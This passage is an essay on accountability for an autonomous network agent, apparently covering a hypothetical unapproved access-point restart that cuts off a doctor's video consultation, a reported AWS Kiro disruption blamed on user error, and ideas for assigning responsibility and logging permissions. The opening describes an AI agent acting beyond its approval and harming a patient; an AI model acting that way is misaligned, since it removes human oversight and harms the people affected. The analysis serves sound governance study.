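Suppose the agent restarts an access point without an engineer's approval and cuts off a doctor's video call with a patient. The engineer on call may have had no chance to stop the restart, so it may be unfair to blame her.

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish has called this kind of person a "moral crumple zone", because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled. Amazon came close to treating its engineer this way when it blamed the Cost Explorer disruption on user error, although the engineer had more access than expected. TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap* quotes Kyler Middleton, an engineer at another company, who thought engineers generally shouldn't be able to run commands in production without peer review. On that view, the fault lies largely with whoever set up the access.

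Malik complains that organisations treat human errors as a chance to learn and AI errors as system failures. Organisations have good reason to treat them differently, because an engineer who cuts off a doctor's call will usually be more careful the next day, whereas an agent will repeat the mistake until somebody changes it or its limits.

The team can settle most questions of responsibility before the first unapproved restart. The head of network operations is responsible for the conditions under which the agent may act without approval, for example if those conditions should have excluded floors with video consultations. If the agent acts outside the conditions, the team that runs it has to explain how the executor allowed that. The engineer on call is responsible only for responding to alerts that reached her. The organisation remains answerable to the patient in every case.

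Each log entry should include the number of the permission under which the agent acted. An investigator can then find out, even months later, who signed the permission, what evidence they had, and whether the floor with the video consultations was on the list.
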